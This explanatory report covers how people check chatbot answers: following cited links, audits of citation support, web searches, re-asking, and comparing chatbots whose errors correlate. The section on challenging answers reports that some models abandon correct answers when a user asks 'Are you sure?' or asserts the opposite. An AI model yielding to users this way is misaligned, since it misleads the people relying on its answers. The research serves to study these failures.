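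All 30 participants consulted at least three sources when using Google. When using Bing Chat, half of them clicked on the links it supplied to check whether it had summarised those pages correctly. Dabran-Zivan and colleagues call this "representation evaluation". All but four participants either did it or mentioned it in their interviews. They did this instead of checking whether reliable sources agreed, as people usually do when they compare websites.

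Checking the summary against the page is worthwhile, because it tests for support and chatbots do misreport their sources. But it can't catch a mistake on the page itself. Suppose the pharmacy page in the syrup example itself gives the dose for children aged two and over. The parent will find that the chatbot reported the page accurately, but the child will still be too young for the syrup.

A calculation with invented figures shows how much this matters. Say that 90 of 100 claims are true and that the linked pages support 80 of those 90. Of the 10 false claims, the model misreported the page in six cases and copied the page's own mistake in four. The likelihood ratio for finding support on the linked page is

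$$\frac{80/90}{4/10} \approx 2.2$$

When the linked page supports a claim, the chance that the claim is true rises from 90 per cent to about 95. An unconnected source that backs just as many of the true claims but only one of the 10 false ones would raise it to nearly 99 per cent. The linked page is more useful when it fails to support the claim. That happens with 16 of the 100 claims, six of which are false, so the chance of an error rises from 10 per cent to more than a third.

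Some people judge an answer by the names of its sources without opening the pages. Twelve of the 30 participants told Dabran-Zivan and colleagues that they judged Bing Chat by what they already knew of the sites it cited. This could lower their opinion of the chatbot as well as raise it, and one computer science student was dissatisfied because it had offered news sites when he wanted scientific sources. Another participant trusted the answer and said, "It never occurred to me to go into the sources it gave". Most of the group had little experience of chatbots, and they knew that researchers were watching, so the study is better evidence that these habits exist than of how common they are.

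Researchers at Northwestern University interviewed 20 people about getting news from AI. *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, reports a preview of the findings from Nick Hagar, one of the researchers. Participants scanned the citations for outlets such as CNN or the New York Times, often without clicking. Some described trust as "a transitive property", meaning that because they trusted CNN, they could trust what the AI was telling them.

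CNN's reputation is a reason to believe what CNN has published, but the chatbot wrote the sentence in the answer, and CNN's article may not support it. Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the sites cited in AI Overviews was largely unrelated to whether the pages supported the text, so a familiar name is little help in judging whether a source backs up an answer. For high-stakes stories, though, the people in the Northwestern interviews still went to authoritative outlets, according to Hagar.

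### How often the pages support the answer

Four audits from 2026 compared AI answers with their sources. Xu and colleagues collected Google's AI Overviews for trending searches in March and April. They used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 small claims and compare each one with the cited pages. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 health questions to Google in September and used a program to judge whether the cited pages supported each statement. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, studied Reddit Answers, a search tool that summarises comments posted on Reddit. *OpenBioRQ* examined the papers that three AI models cited when answering unsolved questions in biomedical research.

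| Audit | What the auditors judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Small claims in AI Overviews, mostly on sport, entertainment and news | 11.0% unsupported |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Cited statements in AI Overviews on health | About 43% unsupported |
| Goyal and colleagues | Small claims in Reddit Answers | 11.0% or 28.8% unsupported, depending on the checker |
| *OpenBioRQ* | Citations of real biomedical papers | 46.7% partly supported the claim, 15.9% were the wrong paper |

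Xu and colleagues report that 11.0 per cent of the claims in the overviews were unsupported, an average of 1.4 per overview. The cited pages did not mention most of these claims, and contradicted about a quarter of them. One overview described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon, but a cited page explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. A reader who opened that page would have seen that the mission and destination matched, and could easily have missed the difference.

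Someone who opens a single link will find support less often than this figure implies. Xu and colleagues compared each claim with all the pages cited in the overview, typically eight. They also counted a claim as supported if the pages backed it only in vague terms. For example, they counted a finishing time for the 2026 Oscars as supported, though the closest evidence was a page about the 2025 ceremony. Counting these vague cases as unsupported would raise the figure from 11.0 to 15.4 per cent. But the audit left out links to YouTube, Facebook and other social media, which may have contained some of the missing support. When two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts, they agreed with 98.

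Agnoli and colleagues studied the same Google feature and found a far higher rate. Their questions were harder, averaging 44 words, and came from a set written to test medical AI. They also judged whole statements, which are more likely than small claims to contain an unsupported detail. When one parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, the overview told her to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages said to do that. The checking program was less reliable than the one Xu and colleagues used. It agreed with human judges on 81 of 100 statements and was usually too strict when it disagreed, so Agnoli and colleagues adjusted their estimate.

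The Reddit audit shows how much a result can depend on the checker. Goyal and colleagues ran 2,000 claims through two programs. MiniCheck, a model built to compare statements with documents, found no support for 28.8 per cent of them, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini found none for 11.0 per cent. GPT-4o-mini rejected only 174 of the 576 claims that MiniCheck rejected (8.7 per cent of all the claims). Goyal and colleagues treat neither rate as the true one. Reddit Answers rewords and combines many comments, which makes it hard to decide whether a claim has support. The programs also searched more widely than most users would, including comments that Reddit Answers had retrieved but not displayed.

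*OpenBioRQ* provides the most relevant evidence on partial confirmation. Nearly all the citations from two of the three models led to real papers, so checking only that a paper existed would have told a reader very little. Of 4,649 real citations, 37.4 per cent supported the claim and 46.7 per cent supported part of it. A reader who opened one of these papers was therefore most likely to find only part of the claim confirmed. The problem is probably smaller in everyday use, because these were specialist questions without settled answers. Vykopal and colleagues found support rates of 74 to 86 per cent for general chatbot answers, roughly twice as high.

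An answer can be well supported by its sources and still be inaccurate. Agnoli and colleagues also had a language model grade the overviews against criteria written by doctors, and found no relationship between an overview's accuracy and how well its sources supported it. The overviews earned only 21.6 per cent of the points for completeness. Links are little help in finding omissions, because a reader who compares each sentence with its source checks only what the answer contains and may never notice a missing warning.

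Sometimes there is no link to follow. About a fifth of the statements in the health overviews were factual claims without a citation, and some overviews cited no sources. Agnoli and colleagues found no sources in 17.6 per cent of overviews for questions they classed as high-risk, such as possible emergencies, compared with 6.4 per cent for low-risk questions.

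## Searching the web or asking another chatbot

The links in an answer can show whether the chatbot reported a page correctly, but they seldom expose a mistake on the page itself. To catch one, a reader needs another source, and most people turn to a search engine. In *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, Huang and Hong (2025) asked 15 young people with computing backgrounds how they verified AI answers. All 15 named Google, and six also mentioned other AI tools such as Claude or Gemini.

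How much an outside source adds depends on what the search brings up and on whether the source could have made the same mistake.

### When searching helped

The best evidence for searching comes from Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*. They showed 560 American adults nine questions, each with a language model's answer below it. Three answers were true, three contained a small error and three a large one. A control group saw nothing else. A second group also saw screenshots of the top three Google results for each question. A third group had to run a search themselves, starting from a query the researchers had typed in, and upload a screenshot of what they found. Everyone rated the answers from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate).

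| | True answers | Small errors | Large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Supplied results | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Both kinds of search result made people more sceptical of wrong answers, but only people who searched for themselves also rated true answers higher. For them, the gap between ratings of true answers and ratings of answers with small errors more than doubled, from 0.32 points to 0.74. They were also more confident in their ratings of true answers (4.32 out of 5, against 3.91 in the control group).

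Nahar and colleagues suspect that people discount supplied search results because they see them as the AI confirming its own work. A simpler explanation may be that the supplied results were only screenshots, while people who ran a search could open the pages and read them.

Searching was much less effective against small errors than these differences may suggest. After their own search, people still rated answers with small errors 3.42 on average, above the midpoint of the scale. They were no less confident about those ratings than people who hadn't searched.

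The conditions were also favourable. The search results contained a correct answer in about 91 per cent of cases, everyone in the third group had to search, and nobody had to think of a query. At home, people may not search, may choose a poor query, or may get results that don't contain a correct answer.

### When searching made little difference

Huang and Hong's experiment was less encouraging. Its 15 participants judged ChatGPT's answers to 30 true-or-false questions about Alzheimer's disease, first from their own knowledge and then with ten Google results beside each answer. ChatGPT had answered 28 of the questions correctly. With the search results, participants accepted an average of 21.7 of those 28 answers, up from 19.6. But they also accepted more of the two wrong answers, an average of about 1.5, up from 1.0.

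Across all 15 people, that means acceptances of a wrong answer rose from 15 to 22, out of a possible 30. Huang and Hong counted "I'm not sure" as a rejection. Before the search results appeared, only three of the 15 rejections were outright, so the other 12 must have been "I'm not sure" answers. Most of the change therefore came from unsure people deciding to accept the wrong answer.

One wrong answer said that tremor is common in Alzheimer's disease. The search results mentioned the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, which does cause tremor, but did not explain how the two diseases differ. Three of the 15 people rejected the answer after seeing these results.

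With 15 people and two wrong answers, the experiment can't establish much. The rise in acceptance of wrong answers was borderline statistically significant. Everyone saw the search results on their second look at the same answers, which may have seemed more familiar by then. Participants who opened more links rejected more of the wrong answers (a correlation of 0.63), but this may be because sceptical people open more links.

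The browser experiment by Yazan and colleagues was larger and let people search as they liked. Its chatbot was wrong on half of the questions. The number of AI pages people opened, meaning other chatbots and AI-written search summaries, predicted whether they answered correctly, but the number of ordinary web pages did not. The table converts these results into odds ratios. A figure of 1.2 means that the odds of a correct answer were 1.2 times as high when people opened one standard deviation more pages.

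| Pages opened | All questions | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI pages | 1.22 | 1.70 | 1.12 |
| Ordinary web pages | 0.97 | 0.87 | 1.08 |

Only the first two figures in the top row are distinguishable from 1. When the chatbot was wrong (last column), AI pages and other web pages did about equally well, and neither had a detectable effect, so these results don't show that other AI tools are better than the web for catching a chatbot's mistakes. The advantage of AI pages came from questions the chatbot had answered correctly, where a second AI tool presumably gave people the confidence to accept the chatbot's answer.

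The AI pages may not have caused the improvement. Yazan and colleagues found that people who generally opened more AI pages were more accurate, but a given person did no better on questions where they opened more AI pages than usual. Perhaps people who consult several AI tools are also better at judging answers.

### Why the experiments disagree

The studies differ mainly in what a search could find. Nahar and colleagues used questions for which Google nearly always returned a correct answer. Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which sources conflict, and used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. One question was which non-primate animals first showed that they could recognise themselves in a mirror. Bottlenose dolphins did so in 2001, but a 2006 study of Asian elephants became more famous, and several websites describe the elephants as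 the first. Someone who doubted the chatbot's "Asian elephants" could easily find a page with the same answer.

Participants in that experiment said they mostly relied on agreement between sources. They were right to look beyond the chatbot's own links, which made up only 1 per cent of the ordinary pages they opened. But Yazan and colleagues think many treated a single matching page as enough.

When an experimenter requires one group to search, comparing that group with people who didn't search can show what searching does. When people choose how much to search, the most confused people may open the most pages, which would hide a real benefit. The result for ordinary pages is therefore weak evidence that searching is useless, though it does show that opening more pages doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

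Research on false news had already produced a similar disagreement. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments on people who searched online to evaluate news articles. According to the summary by Yazan and colleagues, searching made people 18 to 22 per cent more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. People with weaker digital skills were especially likely to come across unreliable results.

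*COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* (2023) found that searching the internet lowered the credibility of misleading videos. The average rating that 104 people gave the videos' content fell from 2.2 to 1.9 on a five-point scale. They already doubted the videos before searching, and by then the web probably held plenty of corrections. A false claim that nobody has corrected yet is harder to check by searching, because most of the pages that mention it may repeat it.

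### How the query shapes the result

In the syrup example, the chatbot told the parent that children aged two and over can take the medicine, but the minimum age is actually six. The parent could type "syrup 5 ml age two" into a search engine, or ask "from what age can children take this syrup?" The first query searches for pages that contain the chatbot's answer. If one page wrongly gives the minimum age as two, that query is likely to return it, and the parent may never see the pages that give it as six.

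Some invented figures show the cost. Suppose that the open question does as well as the search for a second pharmacy in the first section, where an agreeing page (60 cases against 6) raised a confidence of 80 per cent to about 98. The query containing the answer might turn up an agreeing page more often in both situations, in 80 cases out of 100 if the claim is true and 40 if it is false. The likelihood ratio falls from 10 to 2, and

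4 × 2 = 8

or odds of 8 to 1, about 89 per cent. The parent is more likely to find confirmation with this query, and it is worth much less.

People sometimes search narrowly, using terms shaped by what they already believe. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies of how prior beliefs influence search terms. In one, participants rated their beliefs on six topics, including nuclear energy and the health effects of caffeine, and then chose search terms to learn more. Scientific American reports that between 9 and 34 per cent of the terms were narrow, depending on the topic. Search engines return results that match the query, so a narrow query tends to leave beliefs unchanged.

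ChatGPT users also came away with stronger beliefs in the direction of their query, according to Tulane University, where Leung works, even though its answers often briefly mentioned opposing views. Encouraging people to consider other perspectives or run more searches had little effect. Changing the search tool to return a broader range of results worked better, which suggests that people will take in contrary evidence if they see it.

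An experiment with chat assistants seems to suggest the opposite. Vykopal and colleagues gave four assistants 100 false or disputed claims, writing sometimes as a fact-checker and sometimes as a person who believed the claim. Of the rated sources GPT-5 gave, 72.8 per cent were credible for the fact-checker and 69.9 per cent for the believer. For Perplexity, an AI search service, the share was 86.3 per cent in both cases.

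The two findings are compatible because Vykopal and colleagues measured whether sources were credible, while Leung and Urminsky measured what people believed afterwards. A question about the dangers of caffeine can return only reputable pages and still leave out the benefits. The claims Vykopal and colleagues tested were also unusually easy to check, since all of them came from articles by fact-checking organisations. Between 16 and 35 per cent of the assistants' citations went to such organisations. By contrast, hardly anyone has published a fact-check of a chatbot's advice about a particular syrup.

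### When several pages count as one

A parent who finds three websites that agree with the chatbot may feel the matter is settled. If each site worked out the age limit independently, and each is three times as likely to agree when the claim is true as when it is false, the combined likelihood ratio is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which raises a confidence of 80 per cent to 99 per cent. But if two of the sites copied the third, the ratio is only 3, and the confidence rises to 92 per cent. If the third site is the pharmacy page from which the chatbot took its answer, the other two add nothing to what that page already showed.

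Even without searching the web, a chatbot can repeat a common mistake from it, because the model learned from text that included many web pages. A reader who checks the answer with a search engine may then find the same mistake. For example, when Yazan and colleagues looked at Wikipedia's article on the most biodiverse countries, it listed more plant species for Venezuela than for Colombia, although the most recent figures from several sources were higher for Colombia. Venezuela was one of the wrong answers they gave their chatbot.

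Language models write some web pages. A website owner who asks a chatbot for an article about children's medicines may publish the same wrong age limit, and the page may not say that a chatbot wrote it. A person who searches Google and reads only the AI Overview has, in effect, asked a second chatbot. To avoid this, Yazan and colleagues sent participants to a version of Google's results without AI Overviews, but participants could switch back.

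Other people deliberately put false pages online. Vykopal and colleagues found at least one disinformation site among the sources in 14 per cent of conversations with GPT-4o and 15 per cent with GPT-5. They counted about 130 citations of such sites across the four assistants on the war in Ukraine, roughly three-quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets. The study's topics attract propaganda, so the rates for everyday questions are probably much lower. Still, a network of sites that repeat one another can make it look as if several sources agree on a false story.

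Tracing a claim to a first-hand source usually helps more than counting the pages that repeat it. For the syrup, the manufacturer's leaflet or the medicines regulator's page is a much better check than a second parenting blog, however confidently it's written.

### Asking the same chatbot again

People who have only a chatbot tend to check less, and when they do check, they ask the chatbot. Ma, Yue and Li (2026), in *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, tracked the eye movements of 96 college students as they worked on problems about the rules for online shopping returns and complaints. A third could use only ChatGPT, a third only the Bing search engine, and a third both. The researchers told everyone to check relevant claims.

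| | ChatGPT only | Bing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to cross-check a claim | 25.0% | 68.8% | 78.1% |
| Viewing time spent on source information | 11.8% | 22.7% | 27.9% |
| Revised their answer | 31.3% | 59.4% | 78.1% |
| Trust in the tool for the task (out of 5) | 4.18 | 3.42 | 3.74 |
| Time for both tasks | 24.2 min | 29.1 min | 26.8 min |
| Score on the second task | 77.0 | 81.7 | 87.0 |

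The first row uses a different standard for each group. Students with Bing had to open and compare at least two sources to count as cross-checking. Students with only ChatGPT counted if they asked it for a second source for the same claim, even though they could not open that source independently. Three-quarters of the ChatGPT group did not ask, despite the easier standard, and this group trusted its tool the most.

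Students with both tools got the highest scores and took less than three minutes longer than those with only ChatGPT. Part of their advantage comes from the marking, which rewarded the quality of sources as well as accuracy. Every student had instructions to check, so the experiment can't show whether people with both tools would check unprompted. It does suggest that starting with a chatbot and verifying the details with a search engine is sensible.

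Asking a chatbot the same question again is easy, and a different answer is a warning. Kalai and colleagues got three different dates for one birthday, so at least two had to be wrong. But getting the same answer again is much weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed an exercise in which 53 people put difficult questions to OpenAI models 50 times each. On graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 per cent of the time in 77 per cent of cases. Its most frequent answer was right in 52 per cent of those consistent cases, compared with 48 per cent of all cases, so consistency had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. For a smaller model that reasoned step by step, the ratio works out at about 1.9.

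Newer models get far more of these questions right, so the 48 per cent is out of date. Repeating a question still gives only a weak signal, though, because a model that has learned a mistake usually makes it again. Repetition is better at exposing guesses, such as the birthdays, than consistent errors.

Challenging the answer is riskier. *Certainty robustness* (2026) tested how models respond when a user asks "Are you sure?" One model went from 169 correct answers to 174, fixing seven mistakes and spoiling two right answers. Another fixed ten and spoiled nine, so its changes helped about as often as they hurt. A third fell from 133 correct answers to 67, so a user who trusted its revised answers would have been misled far more often than helped.

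The wording of the challenge also matters. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) ran about 760,000 controlled trials on eleven leading models, comparing conversations that included a challenge with otherwise identical ones that didn't. The models that changed their answers most when a user asserted the opposite were mostly different from those that changed most when a user only questioned the answer. A chatbot that keeps its answer when the parent asks "Are you sure?" may still change it when the parent says "I thought it was six".

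On questions with a right answer, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. In *Who Flips?* (2026), counterarguments changed models' answers more often on moral disputes, security studies and professional law than on mathematics. Legal questions are also ones that many users can't settle themselves.

Follow-up questions may sometimes help. In the browser experiment, people were slightly more accurate on questions where they sent the chatbot more messages than they usually did. That chatbot could search the web, so a follow-up may have brought in new pages. Asking for the evidence and then reading it is more promising than asking whether the chatbot is sure.

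Users can also ask about the opposite claim in a new conversation. If a chatbot agrees both that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, one of its answers must be wrong, even if the user doesn't know which. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used this test on pairs of models. When both models accepted the same false claim, both also accepted its true opposite in 30 to 78 per cent of cases. The remaining errors were consistent, so the test could not reveal them.

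### What a second chatbot adds

A second chatbot avoids some of these problems, because another company trained it and it may search different pages. Suppose a user is 80 per cent confident in an answer and puts the question to a second chatbot. If the answer is true, the second chatbot agrees in 85 per cent of cases. If it is false, the second chatbot gives the same false answer in only 7 per cent of cases. The likelihood ratio is 85/7, or about 12, and

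4 × 12.1 ≈ 49

or odds of 49 to 1, about 98 per cent. But chatbots learn from much of the same text and can fall for the same misconceptions. If shared errors raise the 7 per cent to 50, the ratio falls to 1.7, and

4 × 1.7 = 6.8

or about 87 per cent. The user has seen exactly the same agreement in both cases. Of every 1,000 such answers, 200 are wrong to begin with. The second chatbot would confirm 14 of these in the first case and 100 in the second.

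Measurements suggest that different chatbots often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average. Random picks among the three wrong options would have matched 33 per cent of the time.

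More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this overlap probably occurs because one wrong option is more tempting than the others, but a user who relies on the agreement is misled either way. Models sold under different brands can also be more closely related than they appear. One model from Google and one from Writer, another AI company, chose the same option on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection.

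*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured the correlation between the errors of 15 more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A correlation of 0 would mean that one model's errors don't help predict another's, and 1 would mean that the models always fail on the same questions. For models from different makers, the average was 0.46 on a mixed set of mostly easy questions and 0.38 on a harder set. The averages for models from the same maker were only slightly higher, at 0.53 and 0.40.

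Gorbett and colleagues give the formula that connects such a correlation to the chance of a shared error. If the two models are wrong with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation is *ρ*, then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho \, s_1 s_2$$

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ measure how much each model's results vary from question to question. For a model with error rate *p*, *s* is the square root of *p* × (1 − *p*). The first part of the sum is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. In the example, the first chatbot is wrong 20 per cent of the time, and the second is wrong on 15 per cent of the questions that the first gets right. Suppose it is also wrong on 55 per cent of the questions that the first gets wrong. Its overall error rate is then 23 per cent, and both are wrong on 11 per cent of questions. A correlation of 0.38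 gives the same figure:

$$0.20 \times 0.23 + 0.38 \times 0.40 \times 0.42 \approx 0.11$$

With a correlation of 0.46, the 55 per cent rises to 65 per cent. So when the first chatbot is wrong, the second would also be wrong in roughly 60 per cent of cases.

Whether two chatbots that are both wrong agree with each other depends on how the user asks. A question such as "Is it true that the age limit is two?" has only one wrong answer, so they always agree. If the user asks an open question such as "What is the age limit?", they can be wrong in different ways. If chatbots that are both wrong give the same answer 60 per cent of the time, as in the comparison of 71 models, two chatbots will agree on a false answer in about 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent of cases.

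| | Agreement when the first answer is false | Confidence after agreement | Confidence after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few shared errors | 7% | 98% | 39% |
| Estimate for an open question | 36% | 90% | 48% |
| Many shared errors | 50% | 87% | 55% |
| Estimate for a yes-or-no question | 60% | 85% | 60% |

The two estimates are rough, since they combine results from different models and from multiple-choice tests. They also leave out web searches, which could make chatbots' answers more or less alike depending on whether they find the same page. Still, the estimates suggest that agreement from a second chatbot removes at most about half of the user's remaining doubt, and that an open question is the better test.

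Adding more chatbots helps less than it seems it should. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that nine leading models acting as judges together provided about as much independent information as two. Chen also tested a larger pool of 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and every one of them failed on 5.2 per cent, more than twice the share that their correlations would predict. (A few faulty answer keys could produce the same pattern, and only 17 problems were involved.)

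Choosing chatbots that write differently from each other may help a little. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models composed their answers to everyday prompts, and found that less similar pairs shared somewhat fewer errors on ten unrelated tests. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, those chosen for their differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. Ordinary users can't easily choose chatbots this way, and whether two chatbots come from different companies is only a rough guide.

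*Health-Related Generative AI Use Alongside and Beyond Professional Care* (Kim, Parkhouse and Leung, 2026) analysed 291 Reddit posts about health. One came from a person who had repeatedly been given the same diagnosis by several AI systems. Clinicians thought the condition too rare to test for, but the person kept pressing for further evaluation. The paper does not judge who was right. The systems had probably all worked from the same description of the symptoms, so they would all have missed any detail the person left out, and their agreement was weaker evidence than the number of systems implied.

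Disagreement between two chatbots is often more useful than agreement. In the table, it lowers the user's confidence from 80 per cent to 60 or below, though it doesn't show which chatbot is wrong. A third chatbot could share an error with one of the first two, so the user would do better to check the leaflet or ring the pharmacist.

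## When a source on the same subject is taken as proof

Whether people follow a chatbot's link or run their own search, they have to judge whether the page they find supports the claim. They can accept a page too easily because it is on the right subject. Suppose the parent in the syrup example finds an article titled "Helping a young child with a blocked nose". It names the syrup, describes the child's symptoms and comes from a pharmacist. So much of it fits the chatbot's answer that it feels like confirmation. But if the article gives no dose or age limit, it is only a topical match, and the parent would have found the same article if the chatbot had got the age limit wrong.

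Search tools make such pages easy to find because they select pages by subject. A parent who searches for the syrup by name will get a list of pages about the syrup. The pages share that subject because of the query, so the match is not evidence about the dose.

### The illusion of relevance

Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched people whose work depends on judging sources run into this problem. They recruited 16 academic researchers, 11 of them PhD students and five postdocs, from fields including law, psychology and data science. Each participant spent half an hour on a task they had already planned to do with a chatbot, such as finding papers on a topic or summarising one, while thinking aloud on a video call. To avoid prompting extra checks, the team told participants only that the study was about how people look for information.

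Some answers seemed more relevant than they were. The first paragraph often paraphrased the prompt, which led participants to expect that the rest would address their question. The sources also had fitting titles or descriptions, but some did not support the claims in the answer. Visani Scozzi and colleagues call this an "illusion of relevance". One participant suspected that a single word in her prompt had brought up a paper unrelated to her question. Its title "was quite relevant", and she could not have known that the paper was unrelated without checking it.

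Another participant wanted papers on storytelling as a way of involving people with health conditions in design. When the second reply seemed to have little to do with storytelling, he assumed he had made a mistake and went back to his first prompt, where the word "narratives" briefly seemed to be the cause. Then he saw that the first reply had mentioned storytelling in its introduction but hadn't suggested any storytelling papers. He had taken the introduction as a sign that the search was working, and he had to reread the whole conversation to find out that it had failed from the start.

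Visani Scozzi and colleagues suggest that this works because people also repeat a question before answering it. In conversation, that gives the other person a chance to correct a misunderstanding, and the answer normally fits the repeated question. A chatbot gives its paraphrase and full answer together, and the two may not match. One participant had learnt to ignore the first paragraph of a chatbot's response.

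Opening the source didn't always show whether the answer was right. A participant checking ChatGPT's mention of "mind perception theory" searched the original paper for the phrase and found nothing. She searched again without "theory" and found "mind perception". The paper did discuss the topic, but finding those two words doesn't show that ChatGPT had described the idea correctly. A shorter search phrase is also more likely to produce a match, whether or not the claim is right.

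Labels can also mislead people into rejecting a source. The participant who was interested in storytelling opened a paper that the academic search tool Consensus had wrongly labelled a systematic review, a structured survey of the research on a question. He did not want reviews, so he discarded the paper.

All these people had research training or were getting it, and nine of the 16 said they did not trust chatbots. The study shows that a fitting title can mislead even careful readers. It can't show how often this happens, because 16 people are too few and the examples are mostly ones the participants noticed. Visani Scozzi and colleagues point out that quick decisions not to check were largely invisible to them, as when someone read a title, found it convincing and moved on.

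### The $5 billion fund

A search can turn up many relevant pages without any support for the answer being checked. For example, one question in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues was which global investment firm had committed a $5 billion fund to India in 2025. The right answer was "none". When the researchers had the chatbot give a wrong answer, it named BlackRock.

The question came from Search Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two AI search tools, and users there had marked both answers as bad. Yazan and colleagues looked into why it was so difficult for AI tools. Several companies had made investments that nearly matched the question. Some dated from earlier years or involved a different amount, some were smaller sums that did not add up to $5 billion, and some came from companies that were not investment firms.

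The chatbot's wrong answer contains three claims: the firm is BlackRock, the fund is worth $5 billion and is for India, and the commitment dates from 2025. The table below is schematic, and the pages and deals in it are invented.

| What the page reports | Right firm | $5 billion for India | In 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's $5 billion India fund, set up in 2022 | Yes | Yes | No |
| The firm's $1 billion India fund, set up in 2025 | Yes | No | Yes |
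| Another company's $5 billion plan for India in 2025 | No | Yes | Yes |

No page meets all three conditions, but someone who reads all three pages will see each condition confirmed twice and could easily conclude that the claim is well supported. The pages describe three different deals, so a reader can't combine them to support the claim, as they sometimes could with two incomplete pages about the same medicine.

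An answer of "none" is also hard to look up, because companies announce the funds they set up, but hardly anyone publishes a page saying that no firm committed $5 billion to India this year. A person who searches for the wrong answer will find a lot of material that seems to support it, and has to infer the right answer from the lack of a complete match.

About 56 per cent of participants opened at least one ordinary web page for this question. They rated its topic the least familiar of the six, at 1.7 out of 7, and were least confident of their answers, at 7.0 out of 10. Accuracy was also low. The browser extension recorded which pages people opened but not what they read there, so nobody knows how many saw a near match and accepted it. Yazan and colleagues' claim that participants treated one agreeing page as enough is an inference from people's accounts of how they decided and from the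 lack of a link between web pages opened and accuracy.

Two of their other questions also depended on a single condition. One asked which country has the most forest per person. French Guiana has more than anywhere else, but it is a territory of France, so the right answer at the time was Suriname. The other asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. Estonia gave internet access a legal basis in 2000 without calling it a human right, and Yazan and colleagues counted France's recognition in 2009 as the first. A reader who found an accurate page about Estonia's law could still wrongly answer 2000.

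Participants did worst on the internet question, although they rated it the second easiest of the six for the chatbot to answer. Some of their errors may come from the question itself, since sources disagreed about it more than about any other and the answer depends on a legal phrase. But the ratings suggest that participants had little idea how much one phrase could matter.

### What a topical match is worth

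The likelihood ratio puts a figure on the difference between matching the subject and supporting the claim. Say a person is 80 per cent confident in an answer, which is odds of 4 to 1. A search turns up a page on the same subject in 95 per cent of cases if the claim is true and in 85 per cent if it is false. These figures are invented, but they should be close together, because people write about syrups and India funds whether or not a chatbot has got the details right. The odds become

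$$4 \times \frac{95}{85} \approx 4.5$$

or about 82 per cent. Now suppose that the person looks for a passage that states the whole claim. This is harder to find, and turns up in only 70 per cent of cases if the claim is true, but in just 5 per cent if it is false. The odds become

$$4 \times \frac{70}{5} = 56$$

or about 98 per cent.

| Finding | Likelihood ratio | Confidence if the person finds it | Confidence if the person doesn't |
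|---|---|---|---|
| A page on the same subject | 1.1 | 82% | 57% |
| A passage that states the whole claim | 14 | 98% | 56% |

Finding a page on the same subject as a chatbot's answer is almost no evidence that the answer is right, because such pages are so easy to find. It is more informative when a search for a medicine brings up nothing about it, since the chatbot may have made up the name.

Of 1,000 claims at this level of confidence, 200 are false. A checker who accepts any page on the same subject will approve 170 of the false claims and catch only 15 per cent of them. A checker who insists on a passage that states the whole claim will approve only 10 of them, but will also fail to confirm 240 of the 800 true claims. Treating every unconfirmed claim as false would mean rejecting those 240 right answers along with 190 wrong ones, so it is better to treat a failed search as a reason to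 look elsewhere.

It would take about 24 independent pages that only cover the same subject to provide as much evidence as one passage that states the whole claim.

A near match can be evidence against a claim. Chatbots sometimes confuse similar things, so a page about a very similar deal from a different year may show where a wrong answer came from. If such a page turned up in 20 per cent of cases when the claim was true and 40 per cent when it was false, the likelihood ratio would be 0.5, and finding the page should lower confidence from 80 per cent to 67. Someone who became more confident because the page met two conditions out of three would be making a mistake.

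A failed search should count for more when the thing would be easy to find if it existed. Financial newspapers would cover a $5 billion fund from a famous firm, so a search might turn up a full statement of the claim in 95 per cent of cases if it were true. With the same 5 per cent rate for false claims, a careful search that found nothing would cut confidence from 80 per cent to about 17 per cent. A reader could therefore reach the answer "none" without finding a page that states it.

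### Why near matches are easy to miss

Psychologists have studied a similar mistake since 1981, when Erickson and Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. People often answered "two", although they knew that the Ark was Noah's. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, report that participants in their first experiment answered 52.3 per cent of such questions as if they contained no error, although they had been warned that some questions might be impossible to answer. When Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into statements and asked whether they were true, people still missed 26.5 per cent of the errors.

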